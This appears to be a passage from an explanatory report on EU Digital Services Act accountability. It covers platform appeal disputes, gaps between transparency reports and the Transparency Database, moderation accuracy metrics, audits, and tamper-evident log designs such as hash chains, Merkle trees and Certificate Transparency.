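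Account suspensions are the clearest failure. Appeals Centre Europe reports that Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. In some cases platforms said they could not find the content, even though the user had given all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. In others they sent the user's profile biography, which was little help. Some platforms argued that Article 21 does not cover bans for repeatedly sharing suspect content, but the Centre disagrees.

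Outsiders can't tell whether a platform has lost a record or won't share it. Either way, the user gets a non-binding ruling that does not address whether the ban was fair. The Centre says frustrated users write to it about this every week.

A platform also has little immediate reason to cooperate, since it may lose on the merits if it sends the post. If it sends nothing, it loses by default but can leave the account suspended. A regulator could treat persistent refusal as a breach of the duty to engage in good faith, but that takes much longer than a single dispute.

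Missing content may also distort the published rates. If platforms were quicker to send posts that plainly broke the rules, the 35% overturn rate for suspensions would understate the share that were mistaken. If they could find only recent or unusual cases, the rate could be too high or too low. It comes from fewer than 150 decisions out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, so it can't be a reliable guide to the rest.

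YouTube drew the strongest criticism in the Centre's first report, in October 2025. The Centre had received no content from the company and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to an AFP report in Dawn. YouTube replied that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for YouTube to share users' data, and pointed to its own appeals system, according to *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* in The Sun Malaysia.

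The privacy concern is reasonable in principle, because a removed video can contain personal information about the user and other people. It is a weaker explanation for what happened after the two sides agreed on data sharing and YouTube sent its first items. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November, says that Google, which owns YouTube, supplied only two of more than 850 items requested between October 2025 and September 2026. YouTube's privacy reply predates that figure and does not address it. The company also maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, which might explain some of the missing items.

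The November report covers 43,000 disputes. When reviewers could see the content, they overturned 74% of the decisions, up from 59% in the previous report, although the periods the two reports cover overlap by six months. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that more than 19,600 disputes initially seemed eligible and that reviewers saw the content in nearly 5,000.

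Part of the increase comes from fraud cases, which the Centre had begun taking, so the rise doesn't show that moderation got worse by 15 percentage points. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 reported scams that platforms had left up. If the totals were exactly 5,000 and 1,000, the rate for everything else would still be about 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the increase. Other changes in who complains, and about what, could explain more. Users can also now give a platform the chance to reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it, which may settle some obvious mistakes before reviewers see them.

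### What regulators have done about complaint systems

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). One problem it identified was that users could not attach documents, such as proof that a Facebook page belonged to them. Failures of this kind can lead to fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026).

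Meta avoided a fine by offering changes. The European Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users who challenge a decision will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission opened the case in April 2024, almost three years before the deadline for the changes.

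The change could matter a great deal in a case like the market photograph, where the user could explain that the text condemned the attack and attach a translation or a news report. The second review would then have information that the first one lacked, which partly answers the Oversight Board's objection to repeating the same process with the same inputs. The new material would help only if the person or model deciding the appeal considered it.

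Nobody outside Meta knows yet how that will work. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship and recorded more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of the work software will do, and wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

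National regulators receive similar complaints. According to InternetUA, Germany's Federal Network Agency received more than 2,000 in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings, and the most common complaint was that platforms had restricted accounts or services without adequate reasons. Dispute bodies, platforms, national regulators and the Commission are discussing best practices for Article 21 cases, including what content the platforms should supply.

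The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content. It can open new proceedings, but in early December 2026 it had none under way on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures.

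## What do transparency reports reveal, and do they match the records?

A transparency report adds up millions of decisions, and until recently outsiders had no easy way to check the totals. That changed in the EU in early 2026, when platforms began to publish their totals in the same categories they use for entries in the Transparency Database. In the first large comparison, some totals matched the number of entries to within a few percent, but one was about 180 times the number of entries, which means that either the total is too high or there are too few entries.

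### One template for all platforms

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the layout of the reports. The largest platforms must report on each half-year within two months of its end, in a machine-readable spreadsheet. The first period ran from July to December 2025. Before then, companies did not always report figures for each service separately. In its last report for Facebook before the change, *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), Meta says it could not always supply figures for Facebook alone.

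The template covers government orders, notices from users, restrictions that platforms impose on their own initiative, complaints, automation, moderators and user numbers. Platforms must also state what share of the dispute bodies' rulings they carried out, information that Appeals Centre Europe often cannot get from them. In a separate written part, they must estimate, where applicable, how many views forbidden content receives before they act on it. Meta refused to publish such a figure for posts waiting in cross-check. An average over all posts would still not show how widely posts from listed accounts spread.

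The European Commission changed the database's categories and keywords to match the reporting template. According to its *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), anyone can now check the reports against the database at scale. If a platform reports a million removals on its own initiative, the database should hold about a million entries for the same months that are also marked as own-initiative.

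The reports aren't easy to read, even in a common format. Kieran Maynard, who built a dashboard that combines reports from 33 services, had to add up several sub-reports for each Google service. He also had to treat empty cells as "zero or not applicable", although removing nothing is very different from not counting removals.

### Do the totals match?

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the new reports with the database on the number of actions, their sources and the use of automation. It uses all 630 million statements of reasons that the EU's eight largest social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025, and also measures how late the entries arrived.

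Platforms initiate most restrictions themselves. The table compares the two counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The study lists YouTube's advertisements separately because Google reports them separately.

| Platform | Entries in the database (millions) | Actions in the report (millions) | Reported actions per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 93 |
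| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 105 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 109 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 153 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | about 2,700 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | about 2,900 |
| YouTube, other content | 0.17 | 29.95 | about 18,000 |
| X | None | 20.87 | – |

Differences of a few percent are unsurprising because the two systems may count at slightly different times. Facebook filed more entries than its report accounts for. The gaps in the lower half of the table need another explanation, and YouTube's is especially odd because the same company's advertising figures match almost perfectly.

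Late filing can't explain gaps this large. The researchers counted entries that arrived during the half-year, so they missed December decisions filed in January but included June decisions filed in July. TikTok's entries typically arrived about 18 days late, a tenth of the period, but more than a third of its reported actions have no entry.

Differences in labelling explain a little more of the mismatch. The report template counts an action as own-initiative unless it followed a government order or a formal notice of illegal content. A removal that follows an ordinary complaint about a breach of the terms therefore counts as own-initiative in the report, but the database has a separate option for such complaints. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million database entries to formal notices but only 2,961 actions in its report, so it also seems to have used that label very differently in the two places.

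But relabelling every entry would not close the gaps, because most of the missing entries are not in the database under any label. Snapchat filed 2.45 million entries of all kinds but reported almost 20 million own-initiative actions. LinkedIn filed 0.18 million entries in total, and X filed 0.22 million. Excluding own-initiative entries about advertisements, YouTube filed 2.9 million, about a tenth of what it would need to close its gap.

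Article 17 of the DSA gives platforms a better excuse for a mismatch. It does not require a statement of reasons when the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam, or when the platform has no way to contact the user. A platform can leave these removals out of the database and still count them in its report. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2025) that X attributed 95% of its actions against accounts in the autumn of 2023 to spam and platform manipulation.

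The 2026 comparison doesn't separate spam from other content, so nobody has shown how much of the gap this exemption explains. It is very unlikely to explain all of X's gap. Another 3% of the company's account actions in 2023, or about 60,000, concerned child sexual exploitation. If spam still made up 95% of X's actions in 2025, about a million other actions should have had entries. X filed no entries for actions it took on its own initiative.

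Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams at X prepare the two sets of data. They graded each platform from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), and X's report scored 4.67, tied for the best, while its database entries scored 1.00, the lowest possible. This fits poor coordination better than a plan to conceal removals, since a company that wanted to hide 21 million actions would not publish the total. But a total is safer to publish than an entry, because nobody can use it to spot a removal with an absurd ground or an impossible date. A platform that finds the entries embarrassing or expensive has little reason to fix the connection quickly.

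The platform sends explanations to users separately from its public entries, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the user received no explanation. A regulator could check by picking some of X's 20.87 million actions from the internal log and asking for the notices sent to those users.

### Counts that outsiders can check

Actions that begin with a notice are easier to trace because somebody outside the platform knows about the notice. YouTube reported 84 actions that followed notices from trusted flaggers, but the database records one. Pinterest reported 362 such actions and X reported 922, but neither filed any entries for them. X also reported 388,095 actions after formal notices from other people and filed no matching entries. However, it filed about 220,000 entries based on unspecified notices, and some of those entries may cover the same actions under a vaguer label.

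Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on the notices they submit. Their records could show whether YouTube's figure of 84 or the database's figure of 1 is closer to the truth, and YouTube controls neither the flaggers nor those records. Ordinary users have no collective record of the notices they submit.

User numbers can also be checked against national statistics. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly tourists to the population, Trujillo and colleagues found 1.65 reported users for every possible user. Google blames some overcounting on privacy limits that stop it recognising one person on several devices, but the researchers point out that the figures refer to signed-in users.

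### Who made the decision, and when?

The reports and the records differ on automation even where their counts match. Meta describes extensive automated moderation in its reports, but marked none of the 237 million entries for Facebook and Instagram as fully automated. When the researchers counted partially automated decisions as automated, Facebook's report and records nearly matched, so Meta probably defines "fully automated" narrowly.

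The earlier study by Trujillo and colleagues suggested that Meta may consider no decision fully automated because people check the accuracy of its software. The researchers disagreed with that reasoning, since checking a system's general accuracy doesn't involve a person in each removal. On Meta's apparent reading, the removal of the market photograph would be only partially automated, although no employee had seen it.

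The template can cause such confusion because the heading and instructions for one column differ. The heading covers measures taken after "detection with solely automated means", but the instructions limit the column to measures taken solely by automated means. If software finds a post and a person decides to remove it, the removal counts under the heading but not under the instructions, so two companies could honestly report very different totals.

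Other mismatches are harder to excuse:

- Pinterest's entries overwhelmingly show no automated detection and a partially automated decision, but its report gives very high levels of full automation.
- YouTube's two counts of restricted advertisements differ by less than 2%, but the automated shares are about as far apart as 100% and 54% would be.
- X marks nearly all its entries as manual and dates almost every decision to the day the content appeared, yet publishes accuracy figures for its automated systems.

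TikTok is more consistent. It marks 91% of its entries as fully automated, and its report gives a similar share.

The law sets no deadline in days for filing entries. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. TikTok and X took longer. Trujillo and colleagues calculated the average delay for each day's submissions, and the median of those averages was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 at X. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period.

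Facebook and Instagram also stopped filing for two days in July, and Pinterest for 16 days in October, but they soon caught up. Those interruptions look like technical faults. X's long backlog suggests that filing was a low priority, though a difficult software change could also have caused it. With such a backlog, researchers tracking X's removals during an election campaign might not see them until after the vote.

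### What has changed since 2023?

The earlier study by Trujillo and colleagues compared reports with the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to the start of January 2024, and the researchers had to do much of the comparison by hand. Some faults they found have since disappeared. For example, TikTok's report gave the automated share of removals as 45%, against 95% in the database, although the periods only partly overlapped. By late 2025 the two sources' figures were close.

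A few hundred of Snapchat's entries wrongly listed trusted flaggers as the source before any regulator had appointed one. The company already had an in-house programme called Trusted Flaggers and had apparently confused it with the regulators' scheme. Someone who saw only the database could easily have thought the entries were made up.

The main faults in X's entries have persisted. In the first 100 days, X marked every entry as manual, although its own report attributed 74% of actions against accounts to automation. In the same period, 99.8% of its entries concerned synthetic media. *When Transparency Falls Short* found no meaningful change in 2024, and the pattern continued in 2025. Meta has also failed to mark anything as fully automated since 2023.

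Pinterest and YouTube were among the most consistent platforms in the first study. Two years later, Pinterest had the largest disagreement over automation, and YouTube had the largest gap in counts of any platform that filed own-initiative entries. Repeating the exercise every six months has not made the numbers converge.

The 2024 study also found that entries stayed vague, which limits what researchers can learn from them. It compared the database's first 100 days with a later period of the same length, from July to October 2024. The average share of entries in the catch-all category "Scope of platform service" fell only from 43% to 41%. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

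As a result, the researchers could rarely tell whether a sudden rise in removals was related to that year's European elections. LinkedIn provided the one clear case. On 11 September it removed an unusually large number of comments that it labelled as election-related misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. If LinkedIn had chosen the catch-all category, the researchers would have learned almost nothing from these removals.

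### Accuracy, precision and recall

The template also requires three measures of how well automated systems work. Suppose users upload a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules. The software removes 520 of those and 22 others by mistake.

| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 520 | 480 |
| Follows the rules | 22 | 998,978 |

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the software handled correctly, is (520 + 998,978) / 1,000,000, which rounds to 1.00. Precision, the share of removals that were right, is 520 / 542 = 0.96. Recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed, is 520 / 1,000 = 0.52.

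The software missed almost half of the content it was meant to detect, yet it scored a perfect 1.00 for accuracy. Software that removed nothing would score 0.999, because when nearly all posts follow the rules, accuracy mostly reflects the share of posts that do.

Facebook reported exactly these three figures for the second half of 2025. For content other than advertisements, YouTube reported an accuracy almost as high, at 0.989, and a precision of 0.864, but a recall of 0.0015. Taken literally, this means its software caught 15 of every 10,000 posts that broke the rules. For advertisements, it reported a recall of 0.9996. Trujillo and colleagues note both recall figures but don't explain the difference. Google may have counted only posts that software removed without human help, or it may have made a mistake.

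The three measures together also make it possible to work out what kind of posts a platform tested its software on. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision and *R* recall, and let *s* be the share of the tested posts that broke the rules. The missed posts make up *s*(1 − *R*) of the sample. For every correct removal there are (1 − *P*)/*P* wrong ones, which adds *sR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. These two kinds of error must add up to 1 − *A*, so:

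*s* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

In the example, the formula gives 0.001, or one post in a thousand, as it should. The last column of the next table shows the formula's results for the platforms' own figures, assuming each platform took all three figures from the same set of posts.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
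| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube, other content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Roughly three-quarters |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
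| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100%, which is impossible |

If the assumption holds, Facebook tested its software on something like ordinary traffic, while nearly all of TikTok's test posts broke the rules. That could happen if TikTok looked only at posts that its systems had already flagged. Its recall of 0.94 would then leave out unflagged violations, which most people would want recall to count. Facebook's recall of 0.52 is much lower but may come from a much harder test. A regulator who ranked platforms by recall could therefore punish the company that had searched most thoroughly for violations its software missed.

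Snapchat's figures cannot all come from the same set of posts. They may be averages over several classifiers, or the company may have measured each on a different sample. YouTube's recall is so low that removing nothing from the same sample would have given the same accuracy, to four decimal places.

The European Commission requires platforms to describe their method but does not prescribe a sample. Until it does, the figures are more useful for following one platform over time than for comparing platforms. Even figures from the same company can measure different things. Facebook's precision of 96% is higher than the 91% Meta gives for mid-2026, but the 91% is worldwide and includes decisions by people.

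Platforms must also break the three measures down by language. These figures could test the claim by Meta's employees that its AI systems do worse outside English. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country, which is a poor substitute where a country has several languages. A single figure for Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German. Pinterest gave neither breakdown, though it does face some difficulty because images without words don't count towards any language.

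### When a platform corrects its report

Companies find mistakes in their reports, and an unmarked correction could hide an old discrepancy. The European Commission lets them publish a new version if they mark it clearly, and requires every version to stay public for at least five years. Snap, which owns Snapchat, followed this rule with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026). It published the first version on 27 February and a second on 1 April, and kept the first available. Snap does not list the changes beside the two versions, so readers have to compare the files themselves.

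Google goes further with YouTube's separate worldwide report. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, bugs in its reporting system distorted the figures for comment removals and restored videos in the third quarter of 2023. The original total of 842,831,976 removed comments was wrong, although it was reported to the last digit. Google published the revised figures next to the originals in May 2024 and named the cause and the quarter in which it had fixed the bugs.

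Platforms have no documented way to correct a database entry like this, and the entries disappear sooner than the reports. If the Commission follows its retention policy, it will begin removing the July 2025 daily files from the download page in late December 2026. The totals for that month will stay public until at least early 2031, but by then only people who saved the files will be able to check the totals.

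Trujillo and colleagues want software to check each report against the template before publication, and suggest that platforms register a hash of the file when they submit it. The template check would have caught TikTok's use of country codes for seven languages and the missing user numbers in YouTube's spreadsheet, where Google had pasted a link to a PDF. It would have caught the missing 30 million entries only if the software also counted the entries in the database.

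### What can auditors test?

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give the auditors access to all relevant data. Auditors can therefore start from the internal log, which the researchers in Pisa could not do. Suppose an auditor draws ten of YouTube's reported removals at random and looks up their identifiers in the database. At the ratio in the 2025 figures, about 0.6% of reported removals would have an entry, so the auditor would most likely find none of the ten. The auditor could then open each case and check whether it was spam, whether the user received a notice and whether a person was involved.

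Even an auditor with full access to the log would not see removals that the platform never logged. If the platform has since deleted a post, the auditor can check that the post's log entry is complete, but not whether the decision to remove it was right.

Most of the published audits have been critical. Meta (2024) reported that three findings in its first audit concerned missing detail in its transparency report, such as a breakdown of its measures by type of violation. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that all 19 audits in 2024 except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, and that 19 of 21 services received a negative opinion in the second round, in late 2025. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had not published an audit.

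These verdicts are less informative than they sound because one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), every Google service failed for this reason, although the company had met 94% of the audited obligations. A missing form could lead to the same overall result as 30 million missing entries. The detailed findings are more useful, and they still show transparency reporting to be a weak point, according to the *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* by KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself.

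The large audit firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG also tried to establish a norm against giving opinions on matters that the Commission was already investigating, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The norm has some justification, since an auditor could prejudice an investigation or contradict it with less evidence. But the Commission usually investigates because it suspects something, so the norm discourages auditors from giving opinions where suspicion is strongest and their opinions would matter most.

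FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, departed from the norm by giving negative opinions in areas under investigation, including X's management of risks to society. X then replaced FTI with BDO, while the other platforms kept their auditors. This doesn't prove that X changed firms because of the criticism, but other auditors will have noticed the change, and each platform chooses and pays its own auditor.

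BDO's 86-page audit report, published by X (2025), describes the firm's tests and how it drew its samples. It covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, ending the day before the harmonised reporting period began, so BDO could not have examined the 20.87 million actions without entries. Snapchat's fairly good audit result also came too early to cover most or all of the period in which its two counts differed by a factor of 29. The third round of audits is the first in which auditors can test a full harmonised report against a platform's own logs.

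A second set of harmonised reports is coming out. TikTok's, published in August, gives 189 million monthly users in the EU (Social Media Today, 2026). TikTok had announced 200 million in a blog post almost a year earlier. Because both sets use the same format, researchers can check whether a gap in the first reports also appears in the second.

### What AI companies publish

Companies that run AI chatbots also ban users, often for fraud, hacking or attempts to produce forbidden material, but they publish much less data about it. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. OpenAI has relied more on case studies of the networks it has shut down. These case studies describe how people misused its models but don't show how often it bans someone by mistake.

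Suppose an AI company bans a million accounts in six months, receives 50,000 appeals and grants 2,000 of them. It can truthfully say that it reversed 0.2% of its bans or that 4% of appeals succeeded. As with the platforms' overturn rates, neither number is an error rate, because some users won't bother to appeal, such as a fraudster with hundreds of disposable accounts or a student who can open a new account in two minutes.

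Outsiders can't compare these totals with individual records either, because the duty to file public statements of reasons doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot. If an AI company's count of bans were wrong by a factor of 180, which is how much YouTube's two counts differ, no public database would show it.

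## How can a log be built so that tampering shows?

The Commission could replace both a daily file of the Transparency Database and its checksum without later users noticing. Cryptographers described a remedy for this kind of weakness in the early 1990s. It makes a log tamper-evident, meaning others can detect a later change even if they can't prevent it. Each fingerprint of the log depends on everything logged before it, and people outside the organisation keep copies of the fingerprints.

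### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, software computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1) ‖ entry i)

H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0), such as a row of zeros.

Suppose a platform's software is meant to remove only posts that score above 0.99, but a fault makes it remove one that scored 0.981. An employee who wants to hide the fault changes the logged score to 0.991. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

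| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Removed post A, score 0.993 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Removed post B, score 0.981 (edited to 0.991) | e04b | 5d93 |
| 3. Restored post A after a complaint | 29fa | b816 |

If the employee changes only the score, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 5d93 but finds e04b in the log. Replacing e04b with 5d93 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose hash depends on the second one. The employee therefore has to recompute every later hash too. A computer can do this quickly even for millions of entries, and afterwards the log is consistent.

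A hash chain therefore exposes an edit by someone who controls the whole log only if somebody else has kept the value 29fa. The company Surety has used such a chain since 1995 and has published its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Surety could not rewrite an old entry undetected without also altering the printed copies held in libraries.

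The value 29fa protects only the three entries before it. If a platform lodged a hash once a week, it could still rewrite up to a week of entries. A mismatch also doesn't show which entry changed. To find the altered score, an investigator would need an older copy of the log or the hashes in between.

### Receipts and random witnesses

Surety's method comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), in which Haber and Stornetta sought a way to prove when a document existed. A laboratory notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages that are hard to replace without leaving marks, but a digital file has no comparable safeguard. A time-stamping service could keep a copy of every document, but its clients would lose their privacy, and the service could still help a dishonest client backdate a document.

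In their linking scheme, clients send the service only a hash. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's number, the hash and details of the previous certificate. When the next request arrives, the service tells the previous client who made it. If somebody later doubts certificate 500, they can ask client 501 for the next certificate, which must contain the hash from request 500, and then go on to client 502. To backdate a document, the service would have to change certificates that other people already hold. The only other way to cheat is to prepare a fake chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

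Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. A random-looking calculation on the document's hash picks the *k* clients who must sign and date it. A forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a share *ε* of the clients are corrupt, finding one takes about *ε*⁻ᵏ attempts on average. With 10% corrupt and 20 signers, that is 10²⁰ attempts. Even with 90% corrupt, about 440 signers would give the same protection.

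### When an intruder takes over the server

An honest company's log can still be altered if somebody breaks into the server. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log whose older entries stay protected after a break-in. The server shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, hashes that key to get the next one, and permanently erases the old key.

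Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards. An intruder who seizes the server after entry 500 therefore finds key 501 but cannot work out any earlier key, so they cannot forge replacements for the older entries. The trusted machine has the starting key, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log.

From entry 501 onwards, the intruder can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can protect those entries, and that an attacker might log a phony break-in hours after the real one. The intruder can also delete old entries, but the trusted machine will discover this the next time the two machines communicate. In a message reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey added that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully when it writes them.

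If the platform itself runs the trusted machine, the scheme protects the log from hackers and most employees, but not from the company. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several machines regularly record each other's hashes in their own logs. Two rival platforms could do this without showing each other any log entries.

### A tree of eight entries

Checking one entry in a hash chain can mean working through all the entries after it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle had used earlier for a directory of encryption keys. In the tree, which they compared to a tournament, each pair of hashes produces one new hash, and this repeats until a single hash is left to publish.

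In a Merkle tree with eight entries, L1 to L8 are the hashes of the entries:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R = H(P ‖ Q) |
| Fours | P = H(A ‖ B), Q = H(C ‖ D) |
| Pairs | A = H(L1 ‖ L2), B = H(L3 ‖ L4), C = H(L5 ‖ L6), D = H(L7 ‖ L8) |
| Entries | L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, L6, L7, L8 |

Suppose a user has entry 3 and a trustworthy copy of the root R. To prove that the entry is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: L4, A and Q. The user then makes four calculations:

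1. Hash entry 3 to get L3.
2. Combine L3 with L4 to get B.
3. Combine A with B to get P.
4. Combine P with Q, and compare the result with R.

If the results match, the user knows that entry 3 is in the tree without having seen the other seven entries. To fake the proof, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. When the log had six entries, its root was S = H(P ‖ C). The operator sends P, C and D. A checker hashes P with C, which should give the old root S. The checker then hashes C with D to get Q, and P with Q, which should give the new root R. Because P and C go into both roots, the first six entries must be the same in both versions. If the operator had changed entry 2, P would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots.

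Real systems also distinguish entries from pairs of hashes, a step the example leaves out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies that software puts one marker in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these markers, someone could pass off the joined hashes L1 ‖ L2 as an entry.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. In August 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,714,634,412 statements of reasons for the previous 180 days. That is fewer than 2³² (about 4.3 billion), so 32 hashes are enough to prove that any one statement is present. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 1 kilobyte. A consistency proof needs at most 33 hashes. With a simple chain, proving that the oldest statement was present could take about 119 gigabytes, even if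 the chain contained only a 32-byte hash of each statement.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) used such trees for a log whose operator nobody trusts, even at the start. On a log of 80 million events, its prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, while a chain might need 800 megabytes. Anyone who submits an event can demand an inclusion proof, and auditors can demand consistency proofs between any two roots.

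Crosby and Wallach insist that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody examines it. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular entry can change it without being caught. Their design therefore needs at least one auditor whom the operator cannot corrupt, and people who submit events must pass the signed roots to auditors immediately.

### One operator, two histories

The operator signs each root together with the time and the number of entries. The signature proves who issued the root, so the operator can't later claim that someone forged it. It does not prove that the entries are true or that everyone received the same root.

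An operator could keep two logs. For example, the platform that removed the photograph of the bombed market could show the user a log that contains the removal and show a regulator one that omits it. Both logs would have valid signatures and working inclusion proofs, and each would be consistent with its own earlier versions. Neither the user nor the regulator could discover this split view by checking only their own copy.

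They can discover it by comparing roots. If two signed roots for the same number of entries differ, the signatures are evidence against the platform. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, the platform won't be able to provide the required consistency proof between them.

Users can't be expected to compare hashes with a regulator themselves, so a tamper-evident log needs witnesses, independent parties that keep its roots. Each witness stores the last root it accepted. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Users' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

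A log must require signatures from a majority of its witnesses to guarantee any protection against an operator who presents conflicting histories. Suppose there are five witnesses and the rule requires two signatures. The operator can show one history to two witnesses and another to two more, and get both signed while all four act honestly. If the rule requires four signatures, two histories need eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. In general, with *n* witnesses and *q* required signatures, at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses must break the rules by signing both histories.

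The witnesses also have to be separate organisations. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in verification software that was meant to require confirmation from several logs. The software did not check that the confirmations came from different logs, so a single compromised log could supply all of them.

A witness that checks only consistency is easy to run because it stores very little. A mirror keeps a full copy of the log, which takes more storage but preserves entries if the operator loses or hides them. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for websites, lets organisations choose either.

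### How the web watches its certificates

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees on a large scale for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a certification authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can make a mistake. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of certificates with its keys. That attack prompted public logs of certificates.

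The logs make a bad certificate visible so that the site's owner can complain, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one. Many browsers reject a certificate without signed receipts from at least two logs, which gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes a case that the logs exposed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for translating website names into numerical addresses. Someone who held one of the certificates' keys and could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to devices that trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

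Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had entered the wrong addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina revoked the last certificate on 4 September 2025, a day after Cloudflare started its investigation.

In this case the logs worked well, but the people watching them did poorly. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and sells customers a service that alerts them to unexpected certificates, yet it missed public evidence about its own address for a year and a half. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not turned on alerts for all its names because its filters could not cope with the number of certificates it has. Outsiders noticed the certificates, and one posted on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Two reports to Cloudflare's programme for security flaws were wrongly sorted before a message on a public mailing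 list reached the right team.

Luck also played a part. Most of the software that uses Cloudflare's service doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these certificates unlogged and they would still have worked.

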